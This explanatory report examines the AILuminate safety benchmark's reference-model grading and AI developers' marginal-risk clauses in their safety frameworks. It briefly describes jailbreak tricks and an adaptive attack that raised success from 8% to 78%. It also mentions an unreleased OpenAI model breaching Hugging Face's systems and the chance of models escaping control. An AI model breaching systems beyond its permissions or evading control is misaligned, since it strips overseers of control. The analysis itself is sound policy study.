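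### How developers report an inherited test

The social-bias test BBQ, an inherited benchmark, can appear to measure different things depending on which results a developer chooses. Some questions don't give enough information to tell, for example, which of two people committed a crime, so a model should say it doesn't know. Others state the answer, and the model has to find it even when it conflicts with a stereotype. Ren and colleagues found that results on the first kind had a correlation with ability of −0.37, compared with 0.77 for the second.

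The bias benchmark BBQ includes questions that can be answered from the text as a contrast with questions that can't. Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind nevertheless reported higher scores on the answerable questions as a safety result. They conclude that a benchmark's instructions do little to control how developers use it, and recommend designing tests so that greater ability alone can't raise the score.

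Anthropic has also kept using BBQ across several generations of models. It published results for Claude 2 in July 2023 and for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Repeating the test lets readers compare generations, but only if they know which kind of question each result covers.

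## A safety benchmark that grades against existing models: AILuminate since December 2024

MLCommons launched AILuminate in December 2024 and made existing models part of its grading scale. Developers therefore don't choose which earlier models to compare with, as they do when they report BBQ results.

MLCommons is a non-profit consortium that grew out of MLPerf, which had measured the speed of machine-learning systems since 2018. It developed AILuminate through a working group open to anyone, though most members were researchers and engineers. According to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson, one of the project's chairs, wanted grades that a non-expert could understand. Ghosh and colleagues intend the overall grade to help people decide whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use, though many of these people will probably never look up the models behind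 the grade.

### What the test covers

The official test has 1,000 prompts in each of 12 hazard categories. Five concern physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Another five are non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are hazards only in some settings. Medical or financial advice, for example, breaks the rules only if it comes without a warning.

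The prompts imitate two kinds of user, neither of them an expert attacker. One asks for harmful material directly, and the other tries a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used software to adapt its prompts to the system it was attacking, and their effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A good grade is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would withstand a skilled attacker.

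MLCommons tuned its evaluator, a panel of language-model judges, to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe ones.

### From a score to a grade

A system's score, *S*, is the percentage of its answers that the evaluator flags as violating the rules. Dividing this by the reference model's score gives the relative ratio, *S\**:

*S\** = *S* of the system under test ÷ *S* of the reference

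A ratio of 0.5 or less gets "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 gets "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 gets "Fair", and 3 or more gets "Poor". "Excellent" doesn't depend on the ratio and requires a score of no more than 0.1%. MLCommons grades each hazard the same way, so an "Excellent" for a single hazard allows at most one flagged answer in 1,000.

The table shows how the bands move with the reference. The scores are invented and much lower than the real ones.

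| Reference score | Excellent | Very Good | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | Up to 0.1% | 0.1% to 0.5% | 0.5% to 1.5% | 1.5% to 3% | 3% or more |
| 0.5% | Up to 0.1% | 0.1% to 0.25% | 0.25% to 0.75% | 0.75% to 1.5% | 1.5% or more |
| 0.2% | Up to 0.1% | No band | 0.1% to 0.3% | 0.3% to 0.6% | 0.6% or more |

A system that scores 1.6% has a ratio of 1.6 against the first reference and gets a grade of "Fair". The same answers give a ratio of 3.2 against the second reference and get a grade of "Poor".

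In the last row, half the reference score is 0.1%, so any system safe enough for "Very Good" already qualifies as "Excellent". If the reference score fell below about 0.07%, "Good" would disappear as well. The scale would then need new cut-offs, because the one for "Excellent" is fixed while the others fall with the reference score.

### The rule for choosing the reference

MLCommons builds the reference from the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, meaning open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The reference score is the worse of the two systems' scores, overall and for each hazard.

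Ghosh and colleagues wanted to calibrate the grades against systems that were well tuned for safety and widely available with present technology. They chose the worse score to ensure that at least two accessible systems earn "Good" or better. Developers therefore can't dismiss "Good" as unattainable, because two small, freely available models have already attained it.

The guarantee comes only from the arithmetic, however. The system that sets the reference score has a ratio of exactly 1 no matter how unsafe it is, and the better of the two has a lower ratio. MLCommons' FAQ, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, describes "Good" in one place as a "competitive" level of safety and in another as the minimum acceptable level given the state of the art. The rule supports the first description, but the second is true only if the best small models are themselves acceptable, an assumption that the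 calculation doesn't test.

Taking the worse score for each hazard also produces a reference that may match neither model. Suppose there were only two hazards, with equal numbers of prompts:

| | Hate | Weapons | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Model Y | 14% | 12% | 13% |
| Reference | 14% | 20% | 15% |
| New chatbot | 20% | 29% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot's ratio | 1.43 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
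| Chatbot's grade | Good | Good | Fair |

On each hazard, the benchmark compares the chatbot with a composite that has the weaknesses of both X and Y, but it compares the chatbot's overall score only with X's. The chatbot can therefore be "Good" on every hazard and "Fair" overall, so a buyer who reads only the hazard grades could get too favourable an impression.

### Who was graded first

Only models that MLCommons tests can join the reference. For the launch, MLCommons included the four vendors it judged to be of greatest public interest: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It gave priority to one further vendor for each planned language, such as Mistral for French. Companies that sponsored the work could choose to be included. MLCommons also tested OLMo, an older model from a non-profit organisation, as a control, because its developers had done less to make it safe. OLMo received "Poor",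 which shows that the test can distinguish between at least some models.

MLCommons worked with the vendors to identify one leading model and one "accessible" or "value" model from each, so companies about to be graded helped choose the candidates for the reference. They could do little to loosen the standard by adding a model, because an unsafe model would not reach the top two and a safe one could only lower the overall reference score, making the standard stricter. Withholding a safe small model would be more effective, since it would leave the reference weaker than it could have been.

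MLCommons lists systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that met its requirements but are missing from the results because their providers had prohibited testing or asked it to omit the results. None of the three appears to be a small open-weight model, so their absence probably affects buyers more than it affects the reference.

In the FAQ, MLCommons also addresses the conflict of interest in having vendors' employees help develop the test. It says that its directors have a legal duty to the organisation, that it defines its tests through an open process and that outside suppliers write the prompts. The reference rule leaves little room for favouritism once the candidates are known, because anyone with the scores could apply it.

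### Which models form the reference

MLCommons' results pages do not name the two models, but the grades narrow the possibilities. These are the small open-weight systems among the fifteen on MLCommons' English list:

| System | Developer | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9b | Google | Very Good |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | Microsoft | Good |
| Llama 3.1 8b | Meta | Good |
| Ministral 8B with output moderation | Mistral | Good |
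| Ministral 8B | Mistral | Fair |
| OLMo 7b | Allen Institute for AI | Poor |

If MLCommons drew the reference from this list, Gemma must be one of the two reference models, because it is the only small system graded "Very Good". The other would have to be one of the three graded "Good", and its score would be the overall reference score. The French results also fit the rule, since the only small models on that page, Gemma 2 9b and Phi 3.5 Mini, are both graded "Good".

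On this reading, MLCommons made the English grades much more lenient by using the worse of the two scores. Gemma's "Very Good" means it gave at most half as many violating answers as the other reference model. If MLCommons had used Gemma's score instead, every ratio would have at least doubled, and the other reference model would have been graded "Fair" at best.

The comparison also mixes bare models with complete systems. The French page describes Gemma and Phi as bare models, with no filters. Companies that offer a model over the internet can add filters, and the grade covers the whole system. Filtering the output of Ministral 8B and Mistral Large raised both from "Fair" to "Good" in English. A commercial chatbot graded "Good" may therefore match a small, unfiltered model only because of its filters.

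A small model may also score well for the wrong reason. When MLCommons ran a pilot test that combined pictures with text, some open systems seemed safe only because they had misunderstood the request. Ghosh and colleagues call this being "safe by accident". They report it for the pilot, not the main test, but it would weaken any reference drawn from less capable models. A model that refuses every request would also do well, since AILuminate doesn't measure usefulness. MLCommons considers such systems outliers.

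### How high the real reference scores are

MLCommons publishes the cut-offs for each hazard in its detailed reports, and the "Poor" cut-off is three times the reference score. In MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, that cut-off is 73.2% for indiscriminate weapons, so the evaluator flagged 24.4% of the reference's answers to prompts about such weapons. A chatbot can earn "Good" on this hazard even if the evaluator flags more than a third of its answers.

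The references in other languages differ. The next table applies the same method to MLCommons' *French (France) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)* and its *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, an unfinished demonstration in Simplified Chinese. Where the Chinese "Poor" cut-off stops at 100%, the calculation uses the boundary between "Good" and "Fair" instead.

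| Hazard | English reference | French reference | Chinese demonstration reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 22.5% | 27.6% | 45.6% |
| Defamation | 17.9% | 12.5% | 32.0% |
| Hate | 11.1% | 9.8% | 32.9% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 24.4% | 30.1% | 59.7% |
| Intellectual property | 18.1% | 11.6% | 43.0% |

The English reference averages 18.7% across all 12 hazards. Neither reference model can have a higher overall rate, because neither does worse than the composite on any hazard. These figures include the evaluator's false alarms, so the true rates of unsafe answers are probably lower.

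References this high make the "Very Good" band so wide that it hides large differences between systems. On the English weapons prompts, the band runs from 0.1% to 12.2% flagged answers, so two systems can share the grade even when one has about a hundred times as many flagged answers as the other.

A grade also means something different in each language. If the evaluator flagged 80% of a system's answers about weapons, the system would be "Poor" in English but "Good" in the Chinese demonstration. For nine of the 12 hazards, three times the Chinese reference's score exceeds 100%, so no system can be graded "Poor" on those hazards. Even a system with 99% of its weapons answers flagged would be "Fair" in Chinese. MLCommons graded 13 of the 15 anonymous systems in that demonstration "Good" or better, and none "Poor".

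The Chinese figures might reflect less safe models, harder prompts or an evaluator that makes more mistakes in Chinese. MLCommons warns that these scores are still changing. But a reader who saw only the grades would have no reason to suspect any of these problems, because a high reference score makes ordinary results look respectable.

### Whether the evaluator's mistakes cancel out

Ghosh and colleagues say that evaluator error is the largest source of uncertainty they have observed and that a result's error band can span several grades. They argue that the reference shares this error, but that is true for only some systems.

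Suppose the evaluator wrongly adds about one percentage point to every score, and the reference's true score is 1%. The table compares two systems.

| True score | True ratio and grade | If only the system's score is wrong | If both scores are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 1.2, Good | 2.2 ÷ 1 = 2.2, Fair | 2.2 ÷ 2 = 1.1, Good |
| 3% | 3, Poor | 4 ÷ 1 = 4, Poor | 4 ÷ 2 = 2, Fair |

The argument works for the first system, which is close to the reference, because sharing the error restores the correct grade. It fails for the second, where sharing the error causes the wrong grade. Errors of this kind favour systems that are worse than the reference and penalise those that are better.

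The effect could be considerable at the scores in the English report. Suppose the evaluator catches every unsafe answer but also flags 10% of safe ones, a rate chosen only for illustration. The reference's 24.4% on weapons would then mean that 16% of its answers were actually unsafe. A system with 36% of its answers flagged would be graded "Good", although its true rate of about 29% should make it "Fair". Another with 13% flagged would also be graded "Good", although its true rate of about 3% should make it "Very Good".

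Evaluator errors that affect all systems alike don't cancel out for the top grade, because "Excellent" depends only on the system's own score, not on a comparison with reference models. If the evaluator wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers, a perfectly safe system would be recorded as giving 1% unsafe answers, ten times the 0.1% limit. Evaluator errors may therefore be part of the reason no system on the English list is rated "Excellent". MLCommons could show how much these errors matter by using its human checks to publish corrected rates.

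### Whether the standard has risen

Safer small models will raise standards, as Ghosh and colleagues expect, only if MLCommons calculates a new reference. Suppose the reference is 18% and a typical new system scores 6%. Its ratio to the reference is 0.33, so its grade is "Very Good". If the best small models have also improved to 6%, an updated reference would lower that grade to "Good".

MLCommons has given no clear public sign that it has redrawn the English reference since 2024. In May 2025, MLCommons (2025) announced an expansion of the benchmark with "updated grades" to help companies compare new models. But in September 2025 its English results page still listed 15 systems, all based on models from 2024. In June 2026, it still described the safety benchmark as version 1.0, with the same grading scale.

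MLCommons ties each official AILuminate score to a release version, so readers need the version number to know which reference a grade is based on. But the published version numbers conflict for the French edition, released in February 2025 at the Paris AI summit. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) calls it version 1.1, while MLCommons' French results page calls it version 1.0.

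Keeping an old reference means that grades from different years remain comparable and the standard can't drift downwards. But an old reference becomes easier to beat, as Feng and colleagues found when they compared software updates only with the original version. MLCommons also tells readers that a good grade compares a system with accessible models "available today", which becomes less accurate each year the reference stays the same.

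Updating the reference need not take much work. If the prompts and evaluator stay the same, MLCommons could test the new small models and divide its existing scores by the new reference. Developers might object, since an unchanged system could receive a lower grade. For a similar situation, MLCommons' rules require anyone who publishes a result from a withdrawn version of the benchmark to declare it obsolete and unsuitable for safety decisions.

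Even a regular update would not tighten every part of the standard. In the earlier example with models X and Y, if a new model Z scored 2% on hate and 22% on weapons, or 12% overall, Z and Y would become the best two. The overall reference would fall from 15% to 13%, but the weapons reference would rise from 20% to 22%. MLCommons could prevent this by choosing the best two systems separately for each hazard.

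The newer AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark, a draft at version 0.5, keeps the hazards and grading logic but also measures how much a system's safety falls when users try to trick it. It uses each system's ordinary performance as the baseline for its performance under attack. Readers would need both scores, because a small fall can reflect a poor starting point rather than resilience. For example, if one system goes from 2% to 12% unsafe answers and another from 20% to 28%, the second has the smaller fall but is less safe in both conditions.

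### Use by standards bodies and governments

International standards do not appear to require AILuminate. MLCommons reports that ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3, two standards on testing AI, cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised methods. A company could therefore follow either standard without using AILuminate's reference model. MLCommons is also helping to write ISO/IEC 42119-8, on what makes a good benchmark, and guidance on applying ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard.

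MLCommons describes ISO as setting broad objectives, which benchmark organisations turn into precise measurements. Under that arrangement, a standard could require "acceptable" safety, while the number that defines "acceptable" comes from AILuminate and therefore depends on its two small models.

Governments have used some of AILuminate's prompts, alongside other tests, in a joint exercise across several languages (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the benchmark in a catalogue of tools (OECD, *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*). Neither is formal adoption. According to the FAQ, the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, doesn't refer to AILuminate, although MLCommons considers the two consistent. No government appears to have made an AILuminate grade a legal requirement.

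Companies may adopt the grades sooner. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced a Global Assurance Program backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. MLCommons plans to offer developers testing before they release a system, and to condense the results into a risk label for managers and other non-specialists. It already encourages organisations to refer to its benchmarks and risk labels when assessing suppliers. Buyers could compare two labels fairly only if both used the same reference, so the label would need to show the language, the version and the date on which MLCommons last chose the two reference models.

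## How companies came to measure risk against competitors' models, 2023 to 2026

MLCommons chooses AILuminate's reference models, and the companies it grades have limited influence over that choice. They have much more freedom in their own safety frameworks, policies that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will add if a model has those capabilities. The safeguards include filters that block requests for help with weapons and security measures that prevent theft of a model's weights. Since 2024, some companies have reserved the right to relax these safeguards if a competitor offers a similar model without them.

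### From an emergency exception to a general clause

In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation in London, describes this promise and its later history.

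Williams and colleagues, also at GovAI, found only a narrow reference to competitors in Anthropic's 2023 policy. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help stop it. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments.

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, which in 2023 had been for stopping a reckless developer. It might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Lowering them no longer had to help stop that developer. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including the risk from its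 own models, and to press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI's first framework, also from 2023, had no such clause. The company added a section on marginal risk in April 2025, when it published OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The section applies if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability, OpenAI's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards, on these conditions:

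- It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Under the last condition, OpenAI could move towards the least careful developer's safeguards but not below them. Anthropic's clause had no such condition. But the condition compares safeguards rather than risks, so a more capable model with slightly better filters could meet it and still be more dangerous. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to the clause at the time.

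In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence, its most explicit clause on competitors, in September. The September version still lets the company lower security for a model if its capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the company a lower score for how it defines acceptable risk, because the new version also lets it justify releasing a model by comparison with competitors.

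Meta made the comparison part of its definition of the critical threshold in the framework it published in February 2025. A model reaches that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. If terrorists could build a weapon using either of two companies' models, each company could truthfully claim that the terrorists would succeed without its model. Neither model would then be critical, although withholding both would prevent the attack. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

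By one count, at least six of the 13 organisations with published frameworks in October 2025 referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. They included Microsoft, which considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon, which asks whether a model gives more help than public research or tools such as internet search. Amazon is a doubtful case because its "existing tools" may not include other AI models. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described when they would weaken safeguards they would otherwise require.

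### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Marginal risk depends on the baseline it is measured against, which company frameworks often leave vague. Jide Alaga and Michael Chen of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, distinguished two kinds of baseline in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025). A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available.

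Suppose that testers ask novices to plan one step in making a biological weapon. The figures in the table are invented.

| What the novices can use | Share who succeed |
|---|---|
| 2023 technology | 2% |
| The riskiest model already available | 10% |
| The new model | 12% |

The new model adds ten percentage points to novices' chance of success compared with the pre-AI baseline, making success six times as likely, but only two points compared with the post-AI baseline. The two-point figure estimates what would change if the company released the model today, since novices could otherwise use the existing one. The ten-point figure shows how much danger AI has added since 2023, and so how much developers could prevent if they all acted together.

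Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' frameworks and found them inconsistent in their choice of baseline. They argue that if developers move to post-AI baselines, each model may look safe enough while the combined risk becomes unacceptable, as could happen through biocreep in drug trials. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar argument. It accepts that comparing a new model with other models can be useful, but calls it a "slippery slope" to justify an open-weight release by comparing it with the developer's previous one.

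It also predicts that using existing models as the baseline could make the overall risk grow exponentially if each release is allowed to increase risk by a fixed percentage. If each release could add only a fixed number of percentage points, risk would grow steadily, but the total increase would still depend on the number of releases. For example, ten companies that each add one point in a month would together add ten. A company can also make each increase look smaller by releasing more often.

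Some choices of baseline could make companies less careful. Koessler and colleagues say it is unclear whether a company should count its own existing models in the baseline, or the models it expects its competitors to release. If companies count their competitors' expected models, each might behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

A pre-AI baseline avoids these problems but requires other evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgment to estimate the risk without language models, then works out how much the models add. The method applies differently to loss of control over an AI system, which has no baseline in a world without AI.

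### The case for looking at competitors

If a dangerous model is freely available, one company's extra safeguards may achieve little. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of building a weapon with a competitor's unguarded model and a 1% chance with an equally capable model that has strong filters. An attacker who knows this will use the unguarded model, so the chance of success stays at 5% no matter how much the other company spends on filters.

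Safeguards can be expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Filters can also refuse legitimate requests, for example from biologists working on vaccines. If such safeguards don't make the world safer, a company could do more good by spending the money on other safety work. Williams and colleagues accept that this reasoning is intuitively plausible but reject the conclusion that companies should already treat it as good practice.

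Comparing two models is also easier than estimating how likely a terrorist attack is.

Other industries also use marginal risk, but rarely to excuse a company because its competitors are worse. Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because another airline had caused more deaths. They found the closest parallel in biological research, where a new laboratory may add relatively little risk if several others already work with the same virus. But unlike AI companies, those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight.

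### What a company would have to establish

Anthropic and OpenAI's reasoning depends on facts about a competitor that may be hard to obtain. Williams and colleagues divide the argument into three steps:

1. The competitor's model has passed a dangerous capability threshold.
2. The competitor has not put equivalent safeguards in place.
3. The company can weaken its own safeguards without meaningfully increasing the total risk.

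At step 1, a company may overestimate the other model. Companies find even their own models difficult to assess. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. To assess a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on published claims, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on tests that differ from its own.

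A company may also underestimate the competitor's safeguards at step 2. Developers keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't identify all of them from a model's answers. Two developers can reach the same level of protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they would struggle to judge a competitor's.

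Both mistakes would lead a company to weaken safeguards it should have kept. Commercial pressure to release a model makes both more likely, because it gives the company a reason to believe that its competitors are less careful. Moderate uncertainty can also add up across the three judgments. If a company got each one right 80% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time.

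Access to competitors' models would help, and companies can arrange it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they evaluated each other's models. But none of the frameworks explains how a company would carry out the three steps, and the last would be difficult even with perfect information about the competitor.

### OpenAI's open-weight release of August 2025

OpenAI compared its own models with competitors' in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so the safeguards in the published version would not stop a determined attacker.

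OpenAI's researchers therefore tried to make the larger model as dangerous as an attacker could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained it on biological tasks with web browsing, and on cybersecurity exercises in which it had to break into test systems. They then compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

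The retrained model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged below its High threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. Compared with the open-weight models, it might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public, but it did not substantially advance them. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model nearly matched it. Wallace and colleagues wrote that these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

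The comparison was strict in one respect, because the researchers had retrained gpt-oss to be dangerous but mostly measured the competing models as published. An attacker could retrain those models too, which would probably narrow any lead gpt-oss had.

It is harder to tell how much the competitors' models influenced the decision. OpenAI had concluded that even the retrained gpt-oss was below the High threshold, so it did not need its marginal-risk clause. The comparison with other open models supported the release, but OpenAI's account does not show whether the company would have held gpt-oss back if the model had been well ahead of them.

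Open-weight models are also the easiest to compare against. OpenAI could download the competing models and test them, and it knew that attackers could remove their safeguards. A company comparing its model with a closed one has neither advantage.

An open-weight release is difficult to reverse, because people keep their copies. Once OpenAI had released gpt-oss, the next developer could include it in a post-AI baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accepts that a model adds little risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, but observes that most evaluations still don't measure added risk systematically. It adds that a comparison at the time of release can't determine how much harm may follow, so developers should repeat their tests after a significant change, such as giving the model new tools.

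### When the total risk rises anyway

The argument that an attacker will use the less protected model depends on attackers knowing about that model and being able to switch to it easily. Williams and colleagues question both assumptions. In the earlier example, suppose that only 60% of attackers use the unguarded model, while the rest try the careful company's model because it is better known. The attackers' average chance of success is then 3.4%. If the careful company removes its filters, that average rises to 5%, an increase of nearly half.

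Switching is probably easy in most cases, but running an open-weight model can require expensive hardware and technical skill. Attackers who lack either might still be able to use a commercial chatbot.

An attacker may also gain by using two models together. One might be better at designing a biological agent and the other at solving problems in the laboratory. Even if the two are equally dangerous, a company that removes its safeguards gives attackers a new combination. Williams and colleagues think a second unguarded model would probably give attackers at least some additional help.

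The argument is weakest for accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice or encouraging a user's delusions. Nobody seeks out the most dangerous model in these cases, so the number of people harmed depends on how many use each one. Suppose a careless company has 20 million users and a careful one has 100 million:

| | Harm rate at the careful company | People harmed by the careless company | People harmed by the careful company | Total |
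|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the careful company weakens its safeguards | 1 in a million | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| After it matches the careless company | 5 in a million | 100 | 500 | 600 |

The total triples, although neither model is more dangerous than the worst one that was already available.

The same problem arises if a model might escape its developer's control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%. The added risk is smaller if both would escape for the same reason, and larger if escaped models could help each other.

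Marginal risk can also be small because the existing risk is already high. Suppose each careless developer has an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. With one developer, the risk is 50%. A second raises it to 75%, adding 25 points, and a third raises it to 87.5%, adding 12.5 points. The third developer is just as careless as the first, but its marginal risk is only a quarter as large.

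Williams and colleagues describe two ways these comparisons could lower standards across the industry. In a "race to the bottom", one company abandons a safeguard and the others quickly follow to avoid losing business. In the "boiling frog" case, many companies make small changes that each seem reasonable, and nobody notices how much they add up to. Ziosi and colleagues share the second concern and contrast AI with mature safety-critical industries, which usually judge risk against a stable baseline.

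No published evidence shows that a company has yet used one of these clauses to weaken a safeguard. The criticism is therefore mostly a forecast of companies' behavior. It was still reasonable to make it before any company used a clause, because competitors could respond quickly.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy to give more weight to what competitors do. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company had previously promised to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. The new version separated the measures Anthropic expected to take on its own from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not commit to following alone.

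Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. An Anthropic executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

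Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, sets rules for what the company calls marginal risk analysis, which means arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This argument depends on those other risks being unavoidable, but regulation or an agreement between developers might avoid them.

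The rules apply when Anthropic uses marginal risk to help justify going ahead and finds that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk. It must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

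Anthropic also made commitments that could make it more careful because of its competitors. Some of these commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, broadly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close to having one | It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
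| All competitors that have highly capable models, or soon will, have strong safety measures | For its own highly capable models, it will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay |

The commitment in the middle row requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single careless or merely secretive developer can prevent it from applying. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not know enough to tell which situation it is in. It adds that it may also pause in other circumstances, at its own discretion.

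OpenAI's changes came after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. The company was also finding evidence that another model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, linked both developments to the company's work on stronger monitoring and containment.

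OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It had paused some frontier RL training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned RL run. These steps show that a company can slow down without waiting for its competitors, at least briefly and after a serious incident of its own.

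The rewrite may not have changed the marginal-risk clause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, in which the company classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, still referred readers to the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement since then. The separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers OpenAI's legal duties, while the Preparedness Framework continues to set out the company's own approach to the most serious risks.

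### Fixed baselines and absolute limits

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, publish more about what affects risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. Naming the baseline would take little effort and would let readers interpret a claim such as "no significant marginal risk", but a company could still choose the more convenient baseline.

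A fixed baseline would keep the reference point from moving. Anthropic already uses one for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.4, it asks whether a well-resourced team could use a model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. In a footnote, Anthropic explains that "otherwise" means, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Version 3.0 had no such baseline for this threshold, which Anthropic revised in May 2026. The company uses this older baseline to decide whether a model meets the threshold, but may still consider its competitors when deciding how to respond.

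Fixed baselines become harder to test against over time. Developers have withdrawn some of the models of 2023, and volunteers may see AI-generated answers even in an ordinary internet search in 2026. Testers could save results from the old models or keep copies of open-weight ones. A fixed baseline also can't show what one company's decision will change today, so companies would still have a reason to report risk against both the fixed baseline and competitors' current models.

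Even a fixed baseline doesn't determine how much added risk is acceptable. Developers or governments would need an absolute limit for that, which is hard to set and measure for rare catastrophes. Anthropic has taken a smaller step by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution to risk is limited. This gives readers information that a purely relative assessment would omit, but Anthropic can still decide to continue.

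Someone would also have to monitor the total risk across companies, since each company sees mainly its own contribution. Williams and colleagues suggest that a regulator or another body could do this. They report that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, has warned of "risk creep" and suggested that common industry practices might help. European law is partly unclear about when companies may compare themselves with competitors.

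Courts might discourage some uses of the argument. Williams and colleagues give the example of someone who works at five asbestos mines and develops mesothelioma, a cancer that exposure at any two of them would have caused. Each mine could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but in some jurisdictions courts would hold all five liable. An AI company might be especially likely to be held liable if it had recognised a risk, introduced a safeguard and then removed it because a competitor had none. The researchers did not carry out a full legal analysis.

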